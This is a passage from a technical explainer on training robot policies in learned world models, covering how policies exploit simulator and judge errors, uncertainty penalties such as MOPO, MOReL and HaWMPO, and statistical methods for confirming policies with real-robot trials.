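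How far the policy's behaviour has moved from the simulator's training data matters more than the number of updates, because some algorithms change the policy much more in each update. The Doom agent had no demonstrations to start from and searched freely for anything that kept it alive. The *PrimeSim* policy already succeeded about 60% of the time, and 200 updates may have left most of its movements close to those in the recordings.

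The simulated score keeps rising whether or not a policy has begun exploiting the simulator, so a developer can't use it to tell when exploitation starts. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), for example, plotted progress on its real-world tasks using success rates from the world model, and used physical trials for the final results. Testing a few intermediate checkpoints outside the simulator would show whether real success had already peaked.

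### What the training data cover

The simulated tests by Wang and colleagues show that the results depend strongly on the world model's data. They trained a world model on rollouts from 90 simulated tasks, then used it to train policies for four sets of ten new tasks. The policies started with one demonstration of each new task. The researchers used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model that accepts images and video, to judge success.

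The table shows the results of training policies in four world models for the new set that involved unfamiliar objects. Video error here is the Fréchet video distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and actual videos and is lower when they are more alike. The model trained on 2,500 rollouts of the new tasks follows the design of *WoVR* (2026), which warns that policies can exploit errors that build up over a rollout.

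| World model's training data | Video error | Success before | Success after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 other tasks only | 233 | 46.4% | 47.2% | 0.8 points |
| Other tasks and 10 demonstrations of the new ones | 114 | 46.4% | 60.2% | 13.8 points |
| 2,500 rollouts of the new tasks (*WoVR*) | 92 | 46.4% | 71.6% | 25.2 points |
| Other tasks and 500 rollouts of the new ones | 27 | 46.4% | 79.8% | 33.4 points |

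All these success rates come from the physics simulator. Each is based on 500 episodes, so a gain of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. Training in the least accurate model produced no clear improvement, but it did not make the policy noticeably worse. This failure is milder than the one in the Doom experiment, perhaps because the policy started from demonstrations and because Wang and colleagues discarded any simulated success that turned into a failure when they generated the video again.

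A model with lower video error also led to a larger gain in two of the other three sets of tasks. In the third, which had new goals, adding ten demonstrations made the videos more accurate but reduced the gain from 8.0 to 6.2 points. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on this set to less reliable judging. Video error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't determine how much a policy will learn.

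The type of data matters as well as the amount. In the last row of the table, the 500 rollouts came from the starting policy itself, so they included its mistakes. Liu and colleagues also added successful and failed attempts by policies to their demonstrations. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a world model on recordings of a robot playing with objects on its own. On two tasks, policies trained in this model reached real-world success rates up to 65% higher than policies trained in a baseline video model. They also learned to recover from situations that the demonstrations didn't include.

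Tasks that depend on precise contact remain difficult. *WorldSample* (2026) combines training on a real robot with a world model. Its method averaged 82% success on real tasks, compared with 64% and 69% for two earlier methods that learn from generated rollouts. The difference was especially large for insertion and assembly, and smaller for pushing and pick-and-place, which the world model could predict more easily.

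One of those earlier methods, VLAW, alternates between updating the world model with new experience and improving the policy. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports a decline when reproducing VLAW, and therefore checks whether generated rollouts match their commanded actions before training on them. *Dream to Remember* (2026) goes further by not optimising policies for reward in one of its world models, on the grounds that the model isn't accurate enough.

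### When the judge is wrong

A policy can also exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing Qwen3-VL as the judge with a small classifier trained on the ten demonstrations available for each set of tasks. They kept the same world model and turned off the check that discards inconsistent successes. Averaged over the four sets, success rose from 43.4% to 49.4% with Qwen3-VL but fell to 31.7% with the classifier. On the tasks with unfamiliar objects, success with the classifier fell by half, from 46.4% to 23.2%.

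The classifier had learned to recognize success from a few expert demonstrations, and it badly misjudged the policy's less tidy attempts in the world model. When Wang and colleagues used a better world model, trained with ten demonstrations of the new tasks, the damage was smaller, but the policy rewarded by the classifier still finished at 40.0%, below where it had started. The policy rewarded by Qwen3-VL reached 54.5%.

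## Penalties, short rollouts and stopping rules that limit exploitation

Developers can make exploitation harder by lowering the reward where the simulator seems unreliable, keeping simulated rollouts short, or deciding more carefully when to stop training. Some recent systems also retrain the simulator partway through, using new rollouts of the policy. The older methods come from work on fixed logs and physics simulators, and current world-model systems adapt several of them.

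### Penalties for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start with a dynamics model fitted to a log and an estimate u(s, a) of how wrong the model is about action a in state s. They replace the reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

and then train the policy inside the model as usual. The setting λ controls the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example, placing a cup carefully succeeds 60% of the time, while flinging it succeeds 90% of the time in the simulator but only 20% in reality. If u is 0.05 for placing and 0.5 for flinging, the penalised scores with λ at 1 are 0.55 and 0.40, so training favours placing. With λ at 0.5, they are 0.575 and 0.65, so training still favours flinging.

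Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised score never exceeds the policy's real value if u is at least as large as the model's true error everywhere and λ is large enough. Their proof splits the gap between simulated and real value into a sum over steps, much as Zhu and colleagues do. If the penalty at each step is at least as large as that step's term, no overestimate remains. But the required λ can be as high as 99 with rewards of up to 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, so a u of 0.01 would cancel almost all of even the maximum reward for a step.

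In practice, developers tune λ and use a rough estimate of u. They train an ensemble of networks that each predict the next state and a standard deviation for that prediction, then use the largest standard deviation as u. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) calls such estimates heuristics, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. Even so, Yu and colleagues report that MOPO outperformed the same training method without the penalty, including on two tasks that required behaviour outside the log. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later applied the penalty to a learned model for training real robots.

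*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a cutoff instead. A detector labels a state-action pair "known" only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be below a limit. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the rollout moves to a state called HALT, where the policy receives a large negative reward at every remaining step. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the practical detector labels a pair unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. MOReL had the best results on 12 of 20 benchmark combinations, compared with 5 for the best earlier method. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule but ends the rollout without the negative reward.

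MOReL's cutoff is stricter than MOPO's penalty. Under MOPO, a policy can take a few risky actions and return to familiar situations, whereas MOReL ends the rollout at the first risky action.

### Short rollouts from recorded states

MOPO builds on MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019. MBPO runs the policy in the learned model for k steps from a recorded state, then updates the policy on a mixture of recorded and generated steps. Errors can therefore build up over only k steps. By the simulation lemma, if the model's error δ is 0.02, the success rate could be wrong by up to 64 percentage points after 50 steps, but by no more than 10 after 5 steps. The safe horizon described earlier follows from the same reasoning.

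A five-step rollout rarely reaches the end of a task, so the policy needs a learned value function to estimate what happens afterwards, and that estimate can also be wrong. The recorded states may also not include situations that only the new policy would reach. MBPO partly solves this by continuing to collect real data as the policy changes, but a developer with a fixed log can't do that.

### SPOTA's stopping rule

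Muratore and colleagues address a different question: whether a policy has overfitted to the particular simulators used in training. Their algorithm, SPOTA, takes a probability distribution over physical settings such as mass and friction, and a limit on how much performance the developer is willing to lose. It works as follows:

1. Draw a set of simulators and train a candidate policy on them.
2. Draw a new set and train a reference policy on it, starting from the candidate. Repeat this several times.
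3. Run the candidate and each reference policy in the reference's own simulators, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. If a reference does worse than the candidate, try the other references in that simulator. If none does better, count the gap as zero.
5. Resample the recorded gaps to calculate an upper confidence limit for their average. Stop if it is below the developer's limit. Otherwise, start again with more simulators.

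If the gap is large, a little training on new simulators improves the candidate policy substantially, so the policy probably depends too much on the simulators it was trained on. The estimated gap tends to shrink as the number of simulators grows, as does the simulation optimization bias defined earlier.

Muratore and colleagues tested the policies on two physical devices without further training. One tilts a plate to keep a ball at its centre, and each policy had 40 four-second rollouts from eight starting positions. The other moves a cart to balance a pole, and each policy had ten eight-second rollouts. SPOTA's policies succeeded in most cases. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's settings solved both tasks in simulation, but succeeded in only two of the real trials with the ball and none with the pole.

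This comparison shows the value of varying the simulator, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. EPOpt, which also trains on varied simulators but doesn't use SPOTA's rule, transferred in most cases too. SPOTA also takes a lot of compute, because every round trains several reference policies as well as the candidate. It can't detect a mistake that all the simulators share, since the candidate and the references will all exploit it.

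### Starting near the difficult part of a task

*WoVR* applies to video the idea of starting rollouts from recorded states. It begins some rollouts just before the point where the policy usually fails. The developer sets this point once per task. The world model receives the recording's first frame and the last four frames before that point, so it doesn't have to generate the whole approach to the difficult grasp or release.

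WoVR also updates the world model once during training. In the main experiments, the researchers trained the world model on 1,500 rollouts of the starting policy, trained the policy inside it, and then collected 1,000 rollouts of the improved policy. They refined the world model with these new rollouts before training the policy further.

The table shows the results of removing each safeguard. All the success rates come from LIBERO's physics simulator, and the policies started with one demonstration per task.

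| Training | Spatial tasks | Object tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 63.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| No update, 1,500 rollouts | 75.4% | 76.2% | 75.8% |
| No update, 2,500 rollouts | 77.8% | 77.2% | 77.5% |
| Update, but no keyframe starts | 81.6% | 77.8% | 79.7% |
| Both safeguards | 84.2% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

The third and last rows use the same number of rollouts, so the 5-point difference comes from whose behaviour the rollouts recorded. Keyframe starts added 2.8 points. If each suite's figure is based on 500 episodes, a common number for LIBERO, the standard error of these differences is about 1.8 points. The benefit of updating is therefore fairly clear, but the gain from keyframe starts could be due to chance. Both gains are small compared with the 26 points gained by training in a world model that was never updated.

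The training curves show why the update helps. Before the update, success in the world model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. The gap was smaller afterwards.

On real robots, WoVR raised average success from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one, with 90 trials per policy on each arm. WMPO, an earlier method without WoVR's safeguards, reached 64.5% and 18.9%, but it also used a different world model.

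A follow-up, *WoVR+*, extends keyframe starts to long tasks. Its main test was packing a phone, which takes about 700 control steps in four stages. When the researchers replayed recorded actions in the world model from the beginning of the task, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated success in the later stages. Its estimates were more accurate when each stage started from recorded frames. They then trained policies in several ways and gave each one 20 real trials of the whole task:

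| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Full rollouts, reward for finishing the task | 50% |
| Full rollouts, reward for each stage | 55% |
| Starts from one keyframe | 50% |
| Starts at each stage, as often as full rollouts reach it | 20% |
| Starts at each stage, equally often | 75% |

Short rollouts weren't enough on their own. The methods in the last two rows used the same world model, rewards and rollout lengths, but the first of these gave the policy less practice at the final stage. That policy completed the final stage in 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the policy that practised all stages equally. With only 20 trials per method, the difference between 75% and 55% could be due to chance.

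WoVR+ also changed the policy's exploration by adding the same random noise to a whole block of commands. Adding independent noise to every command makes the arm jitter, which can make the world model's predictions worse. Sharing the noise raised final success on two simulated tasks from 74% to 92% and from 86% to 94%, though some of this gain may have come from more useful exploration rather than more accurate predictions.

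### Retraining the simulator on the policy's own rollouts

*World-VLA-Loop* trains a policy in a world model that predicts both the next frames and whether the task has succeeded. After each round of training, the researchers run the new policy on a real robot, add its successes and near misses to the data, and retrain the world model. They then train a policy in the new model, starting from the original policy rather than the latest one, to avoid carrying over bad behavior learned in the earlier model.

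In the first round, the policy learned to exploit the world model. When told to push a cube into a dustpan, it sometimes moved in front of the cube, because the world model didn't accurately predict the result of that movement. The second world model was trained on such attempts, and the policy trained in it pushed more precisely.

| Task | Original policy | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
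| Placing a cup | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Pushing a cube | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Each figure comes from 30 physical rollouts. Across both tasks, successes rose from 12 of 60 to 23 after the first round and 31 after the second. The total improvement is clear, but the second round's gain could be due to chance. Real success rose in the first round despite the exploitation, so a policy can improve overall while learning some behaviour that works only in the simulator.

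The paper's main ablations measure the world model's accuracy, not the policy's success. On the real-world task tested, the generated video showed the correct outcome 90% of the time with the full method and 54% of the time when near misses were left out of the training data. This agrees with earlier evidence that failure data can correct a simulator that predicts success too often. Removing the part of the model that predicts success lowered accuracy to 80%, even though the researchers judged the outcome from the video.

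### Lower rewards for suspect video

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses penalties, but trains a separate network to detect errors in generated video. To create training data for this detector, the researchers run the world model on recorded actions and compare its videos with what really happened. They score the errors in each eight-frame clip on visual content, depth, motion and image quality, then combine the scores. The detector learns to predict the combined score from the generated clip, the actions, the current frame and the first frame, so it doesn't need the real outcome during policy training.

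If H is the detector's score, from 0 for reliable to 1 for badly wrong, the new reward is

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

If α is 0.3 and H is 0.8, a success earns 0.76 instead of 1. In the earlier GRPO example, where three careful placements and one fling counted as successes in a group of eight, the fling's advantage would fall from 1 to about 0.6. But if the fling were the only success, the penalty would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the reward. The penalty is therefore weakest in difficult scenes, where false successes have the most influence. It also can't help when the video wrongly shows a failure, since the reward is already zero.

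After 200 training steps, HaWMPO averaged 63.7% success on three LIBERO suites, compared with 60.9% for the strongest baseline, a version of WoVR without the world-model update. The baseline's results are identical to those of HaWMPO without its detector, so this comparison also isolates the detector's effect:

| Suite | Without detector | With detector |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 69.2% | 77.2% |
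| Object | 49.6% | 52.2% |
| Goal | 64.0% | 61.6% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the Spatial suite. On the Object suite, success without the detector peaked at 54.2% after 120 steps and then fell, so stopping there would have done at least as well as using the detector for all 200 steps. The fall is small enough to be noise. In tests on a real robot, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the starting policy. These differences are too small to show an improvement.

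### When the warning signal is wrong

All these penalties and cutoffs depend on an estimate of how unreliable the simulator is, and that estimate can be wrong. With MOPO's penalty, training in effect maximises J + b − λU, where J is the true return, b is the simulator's overestimate of it, and U is the total estimated uncertainty over a rollout. Training therefore favours behaviour that the simulator overrates and whose uncertainty is underestimated, so Goodhart's law applies to the penalty as well as to the reward.

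An ensemble is especially likely to miss errors that come from its training data, because disagreement between the networks reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose every released cup in the log lands upright. The networks could then all learn that released cups land upright, and agree that a flung cup would too. If this lowered u for flinging from 0.5 to 0.05, the same as for placing, no value of λ would make placing score higher. Using the networks' predicted standard deviations, as MOPO does, doesn't solve this. A network learns from the log how much outcomes vary, so for an unfamiliar action it extrapolates the standard deviation just as it extrapolates the outcome.

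HaWMPO's detector learns from real outcomes, so it can recognise an error that every copy of the world model would make. In a test on 50 clips labelled by people, it gave a bad clip a higher score than a good one 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, so sharp video does not indicate accuracy. However, these clips came from recorded trajectories, and a policy trained for hundreds of steps against the detector may produce clips unlike any in the detector's training data.

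Retraining the simulator on data from running the policy outside it doesn't require a signal that warns of simulator errors, because the data show what the policy's actions really do. But this corrects an error only after the policy has begun to exploit it, and the policy can learn to exploit another in the next round of training.

### The cost of caution

A penalty strong enough to stop exploitation can also reject good policies that behave in new ways. Suppose a new grasp succeeds 85% of the time in both the simulator and reality, but appears so rarely in the recordings that its u is 0.4. With λ at 1, it scores 0.45, below the 0.55 for careful placing, although its real success rate is 25 points higher. Only a λ between about 0.67 and 0.71 would reject flinging and still rank the new grasp above placing. If u for the grasp were 0.5, the same as for flinging, no λ would do both.

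MOPO's theory shows the same drawback. Suppose a policy has a real value J and its total penalty averages P. If the penalty is at least as large as the simulator's errors, the policy's simulated value can be at most P below J, and the penalty then subtracts another P. Training is therefore guaranteed to find a policy with a real value of at least J − 2P. For the new grasp, J is 85% and P is 40 points, so the guarantee is only 5%.

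MOReL can be even more restrictive. Kidambi and colleagues note that its detector may label a situation unknown even when the model is accurate there, because it labels everything it can't guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99, their bound allows a regret of 37% of the full range of possible values if the best policy first does something unknown after 100 steps, and 90% if it does so after ten. These are worst cases, but caution also reduces performance in practice. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the log contains expert behaviour.

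The right amount of caution also varies between tasks. Chen and colleagues found that an α of 0.3 worked best on the Spatial and Object suites, while the Goal suite needed an α of 1, which raised success to 66.2%. The penalised score can't be used to choose the best setting, because a stronger penalty lowers a given policy's score whether or not the policy exploits an error. Chen and colleagues could compare the settings only because they could test the resulting policies in LIBERO's physics simulator.

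## Testing shortlisted policies on real robots

A developer who has ranked or trained policies in a learned simulator still has to test the best few on a real robot. Real trials have no simulator bias, but if the developer tests several policies and reports the top score, that score tends to be too high because of the winner's curse. Confirmatory trials avoid this because they are new real trials whose results were not used to choose the policy or tune the simulator.

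### Planning a confirmatory test

The developer should settle almost everything before the first trial:

1. Freeze the shortlist. Save the exact checkpoints and their settings, and change nothing until the test is over.
2. Choose the starting scenes by drawing them at random from the conditions in which the robot will work.
3. Write down what counts as a success, including the time limit and borderline cases such as a cup that lands on the edge of the plate.
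4. Fix the number of trials, or the rule for stopping.
5. Run the policies in a random order within each session, so that a worn gripper or fading daylight doesn't affect one policy more than the others.
6. Have someone score the trials without knowing which policy was running or how it did in the simulator.
7. Count only the new trials. Any that helped to choose the shortlist or tune the simulator may have favoured the winner by luck.

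The choice of scenes determines how widely the result applies. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested towel-folding policies in five starting arrangements, ten times each. Suppose a policy's success rate averages 75% across arrangements, with a standard deviation of 30 points. Fifty trials would measure that average with a standard error of about 6 points if each used a different random arrangement, but about 14 points if they were split evenly among five. Running more trials in the same five arrangements would barely reduce the error.

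A loose success rule can also distort the result. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to decide whether a robot had succeeded or should try again. Most of the remaining failures were attempts that GPT-4o had wrongly passed. In a task to fetch coffee beans from a cupboard, a similar automatic check accepted partly open doors, which the robot then hit.

The same project blinded its evaluator, which is rare. Cui and colleagues sent four checkpoints to someone who didn't know their simulation results, and the real results broadly agreed with the simulated ones. The project used a conventional physics simulator, but a developer could use the same procedure with a learned one.

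Results can also vary between sessions. For *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested each policy in two sessions of 10 to 32 trials per task, with the same starting states for every method. One policy opened a drawer in 2 of 10 trials in one session and 5 of 10 in the other. Chance alone could explain the difference, but so could a change in the setup. Running every policy in every session makes the comparison less sensitive to such changes.

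### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose policy A truly succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 70%. The developer uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference between equally good policies 5% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, known as 80% power, each policy needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290 trials

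The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the power. At the pace Sandhu and colleagues measured for manual testing, the 580 trials would take 39 hours of robot station time and 23 hours of a person's time.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the difference between the policies' success rates. Telling 80% from 60% takes about 80 trials per policy, while telling 80% from 75% takes about 1,090. With 25 trials per policy, which is typical in robotics, the test would detect a difference between 80% and 70% only 13% of the time.

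Running both policies from the same starting scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed. If some scenes are hard for both policies, their results will tend to agree, and less of the difference between them will be due to the choice of scenes. If the two policies' outcomes in the same scene have a correlation of 0.5, about 150 scenes would be enough instead of 290.

A developer who only has to choose a policy needs less evidence. Running 25 trials of each and picking the policy that does better would select the 80% policy about 79% of the time. A developer needs the larger test to claim that one policy is better, or to justify replacing a policy that already works.

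### Dividing the trials among a shortlist

Suppose a developer can run 300 real trials, and every policy on the shortlist has a true success rate of 75%. The table shows what happens if the developer divides the trials equally among the policies and reports the highest score.

| Policies tested | Trials per policy | Standard error of each score | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
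| 1 | 300 | 2.5 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 100 | 4.3 points | 3.7 points |
| 10 | 30 | 7.9 points | 12 points |

With ten policies, the winner will score about 87% on average, though it is no better than the others.

Policies on a real shortlist usually differ, so testing more than one can be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 100 policies, the one with the highest simulator score succeeds 68.9% of the time in reality. If the developer instead splits 300 real trials evenly among the simulator's top three and picks whichever does best in those trials, the chosen policy's real success rate averages about 69.7%. With a shortlist of ten, the average drops to about 68.4%, which is worse than running no real trials. Each policy then gets only thirty trials, and the results are so noisy that the developer often rejects a better policy with a higher simulator score. Choosing on the simulated and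 real results together would avoid this loss.

The simplest way to get an unbiased score for the winner is to set aside some trials for the end. The developer could run each of the ten policies 20 times, pick one, and use the remaining 100 trials on that policy alone. The score from those 100 trials would have a standard error of 4.3 points and no winner's curse, but the choice of policy would rest on fewer trials.

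Another remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For ten confidence intervals to all be correct together 95% of the time, each must be a 99.5% interval, which extends 2.8 standard errors either side of the score instead of 1.96. With 30 trials per policy, 2.8 standard errors is about 22 percentage points. If the developer compares every pair of policies, distinguishing a policy that scores 80% from one that scores 70% takes about 390 trials per policy with three policies and 620 with ten.

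The corrections of Andrews and colleagues are also more useful for real-robot results than for simulator scores, because real trials in randomly chosen scenes have no policy-specific bias.

### Stopping early

A fixed number of trials is wasteful if one policy is much better. But the developer can't keep checking the results and stop as soon as the difference looks significant. Someone who tests at the 5% level ten times during an experiment, at equal intervals, will wrongly find a difference between equally good policies about 19% of the time. Adding trials after an inconclusive result and testing again causes the same problem.

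Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. The method in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, published in March 2025, is called STEP and compares a new policy with a baseline on success or failure:

1. The developer chooses an error rate, α, and a maximum number of trials per policy, N.
2. Before any trials, a program works out which results are lopsided enough to justify stopping after each round. It makes this set of results as large as it can, while keeping the chance of a false win for the new policy by round n to at most αn/N, whatever the two policies' true success rates.
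3. The developer runs each policy once, adds the results to the two success counts and checks whether they justify stopping.
4. If they don't, the developer runs another round. If neither policy has won after N rounds, the test ends without a decision.

With an error rate of 5% and a maximum of 50 trials, the permitted chance of a false win grows by 0.1 percentage points per round.

Snyder and colleagues applied this rule to recorded results from real robots. The first comparison below is between two checkpoints of one policy, the second is between one policy's performance with unfamiliar objects and with familiar ones, and the third is between two publicly available policies, Octo and OpenVLA.

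| Task | Observed success rates | Trials per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 |

The ranges reflect different maximums, from 50 to 500 trials per policy. A generous maximum therefore added only a few trials. If the observed rates for the carrot task were the true rates, a reliable decision would need a maximum of about 500 trials per policy.

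STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The largest saving was in a comparison of two policies on three tasks in a physics simulator, where STEP needed a total of 392 trials per policy. Two earlier methods needed 554 and 578, and a fixed plan would have needed 1,500.

A test that stops early gives good evidence of which policy is better, but it tends to exaggerate the difference. It stops when the observed gap is large, and luck has often contributed to that gap. A developer who needs to know the winner's success rate should run a fixed number of fresh trials afterwards.

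### Comparing graded results

Scoring only success or failure is crude because a robot that puts away five of six dishes gets the same score as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) introduced N-SCORE, a successor to STEP that accepts any score between 0 and 1.

The method resembles a series of bets that the new policy is better. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of X = 1. After each round, in which the new policy scores r₁ and the old one r₀, the stake becomes

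X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)]

Here ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. The method calculates it from earlier rounds, before the new scores come in. If the error rate is 5%, the new policy counts as better once X reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

For example, if ξ is 0.5 and the new policy scores 0.8 to the old policy's 0.4, the stake grows by 20%. Seventeen such rounds would take it past 20. If the new policy is no better, the stake can't grow on average, whatever the size of the bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, so the developer can check after every round.

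Snyder and colleagues tested N-SCORE on recorded comparisons of two policies on five real tasks and five simulated ones. The tasks had six to eight levels of partial credit. The table shows the total trials for both policies combined, counting the full budget for any task that ended undecided.

| Method | Real robot | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of trials | 500 | 2,000 |
| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 1,280 |
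| N-SCORE, success or failure | 388 | 1,488 |
| N-SCORE, graded | 286 | 598 |
| WSR, graded | 260 | 604 |

N-SCORE needed fewer trials than STEP because it used graded scores. When both methods used only success or failure, N-SCORE needed more. WSR, an older method that also handles graded scores, did about as well as N-SCORE here. N-SCORE had a clearer advantage in a comparison of four policies on real robots, where it separated all four in 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and failed to separate two of them.

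A policy that makes more progress doesn't necessarily succeed more often. On an apple-cutting task, the graded test found a winner after 29 trials per policy, while the tests of success or failure had not found one after 50. A developer whose customers need the whole task done should decide in advance whether more partial progress is enough to pick a winner.

### Learning where to trust the simulator

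Real trials can also guide the search for a good policy, not just test the result. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) describe one such method, called the transferability approach. Two parameters determined the gait of their four-legged robot. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find the gait that covered the most ground in ten seconds in a conventional physics simulator. Over ten runs, the best gait averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm in reality.

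Only two numbers varied between gaits, so the researchers could map the possible gaits with 5,500 tests in simulation and 5,500 on the robot. Many gaits covered more than 900 mm in both, and the simulator was accurate for these. It greatly overrated other gaits, largely because it modelled slipping feet poorly. The search had favoured these overrated gaits.

The transferability approach trains a second model to predict how closely a gait's real path will match its simulated one. The model's inputs are the distance covered, the average height of the robot's body and its final heading, all measured in simulation. The search looks for gaits that travel far in simulation and have a good predicted match. Every 20 generations, the researchers picked the gait that differed most from the others, tested it on the robot and updated the model. At the end, they chose the gait that went farthest in simulation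 among those whose predicted match was good enough.

About ten real tests were enough to find gaits that covered similar distances in simulation and reality. These gaits also travelled further in reality than those from any alternative, including a search that used 20 tests on the robot itself. The best gaits available could cover about 1,500 mm, which was further than these gaits travelled.

This resembles the uncertainty penalties described earlier, but the penalty is based on observed errors instead of disagreement between models. Mouret and colleagues argue that predicting where a simulator fails is easier than predicting how well the robot will perform. A simple rule, such as distrusting any gait in which the robot leaps unrealistically high, may catch many errors.

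Ten tests might be far too few for a modern robot policy, which has millions of parameters and can fail in many more ways. The approach would need a few measures of behaviour, such as how fast the gripper moves and how firmly it holds the cup, that separate trustworthy rollouts from the rest. The real tests that guide the search also can't be used to confirm the chosen policy, because the search has already adapted to their results.

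### Choosing which policy to test next

If the candidates already exist, the developer can use each real result to decide which one to run next. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, start with an estimate of each policy's value from logged data and then update the estimates after every real trial. The method relies on similar policies having similar values. It measures the distance d between two policies as the average difference between the actions they choose in the same recorded states, and assumes that the covariance of their values is

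σ² exp(−d/l)

where σ and l are constants fitted to the data. If one checkpoint does badly, the estimates for checkpoints that behave similarly also drop, although nobody has tested them.

At each step, the method tests the policy with the highest value of

m + √β × s

where m is the current estimate, s is its standard deviation, and β controls how much the method favours uncertain policies. Suppose √β is 1, policy A has an estimate of 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and policy B has 66% with a standard deviation of 10. Their totals are 73 and 76, so B goes next, because it has a better chance of turning out to be very good. When the trials run out, the developer takes the policy with the highest m.

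In simulated robot-arm tasks with 200 candidates, this method needed fewer than 100 trials to more than halve the regret of choosing by logged data alone. Increasing the number of candidates from 25 to 200 made little difference to it, because the additional policies were similar to the existing ones. By contrast, testing every policy the same number of times worked much less well with 200 candidates than with 25. But starting the method with poor estimates, such as those from importance weighting, sometimes gave worse results than starting it with no estimates.

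Konyushkova and colleagues also used recorded results for 36 policies that stacked objects on real robots. The logged-data estimates already ranked these policies very well. The active method reached lower regret after fewer than 200 evaluations, but each evaluation included one stacking attempt with each of five sets of objects, so this could mean almost 1,000 attempts. The results varied a lot between repetitions.

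In another test, they predicted the performance of 69 checkpoints of the best stacking policy and ran the five most promising on the robot. All five scored higher than the existing policy, by 1.6% to 5.0%. The 5.0% figure is probably a little inflated, since it is the best of five results.

A developer could replace the logged-data estimates with scores from a learned simulator. However, the method assumes that the errors in its initial estimates are independent, and a simulator's errors will probably be similar for similar checkpoints. The method could then give too much weight to agreement between those checkpoints' scores.

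Active selection helps narrow a list of policies, but Snyder and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee a limit on the rate of false conclusions. The selected policy still needs a confirmatory test.

A similar method can choose the test conditions for a single policy. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint in 2,331 real trials of three tasks. A model predicted the policy's score under each combination, and the method then tried the conditions that would most reduce the model's uncertainty. With a budget of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with choosing conditions at random. A plain average of the trials would give too much weight to the conditions tested most, so the developer should estimate overall performance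 from the model's predictions.

### Reusing a test over many development cycles

Developers usually test a policy, change it and test it again, often for months. Snyder and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law also applies to statistical significance if researchers make it their target. If a developer makes 20 changes that have no effect and tests each one separately, with a 5% chance of a false win per test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look like an improvement.

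Running new trials after each change keeps earlier lucky results from counting again, but the policy can still overfit to the scenes if they stay the same. After many rounds of tuning on the same 20 arrangements of cups and plates, it may handle those arrangements well and others badly. Using new scenes solves this with little extra work, since someone usually has to put the objects back between trials.

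Stored results from real trials are a harder problem because they can quickly become misleading when a developer repeatedly uses them to check a simulator's predictions, a judge or an estimate from logged data. Statisticians call data kept back for checking a holdout set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem using random data with 10,000 variables and random labels, so no model could truly be more than 50% accurate. They selected 500 variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both the training data and the holdout set. A simple model built from these variables appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets.

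Their remedy, Thresholdout, answers questions about the holdout set without showing it to the analyst:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program measures its accuracy on the training data and on the holdout set.
2. If the two figures are close, the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the holdout figure with some random noise added.
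4. Each such difference uses up part of a fixed budget, and the program stops answering when the budget runs out.

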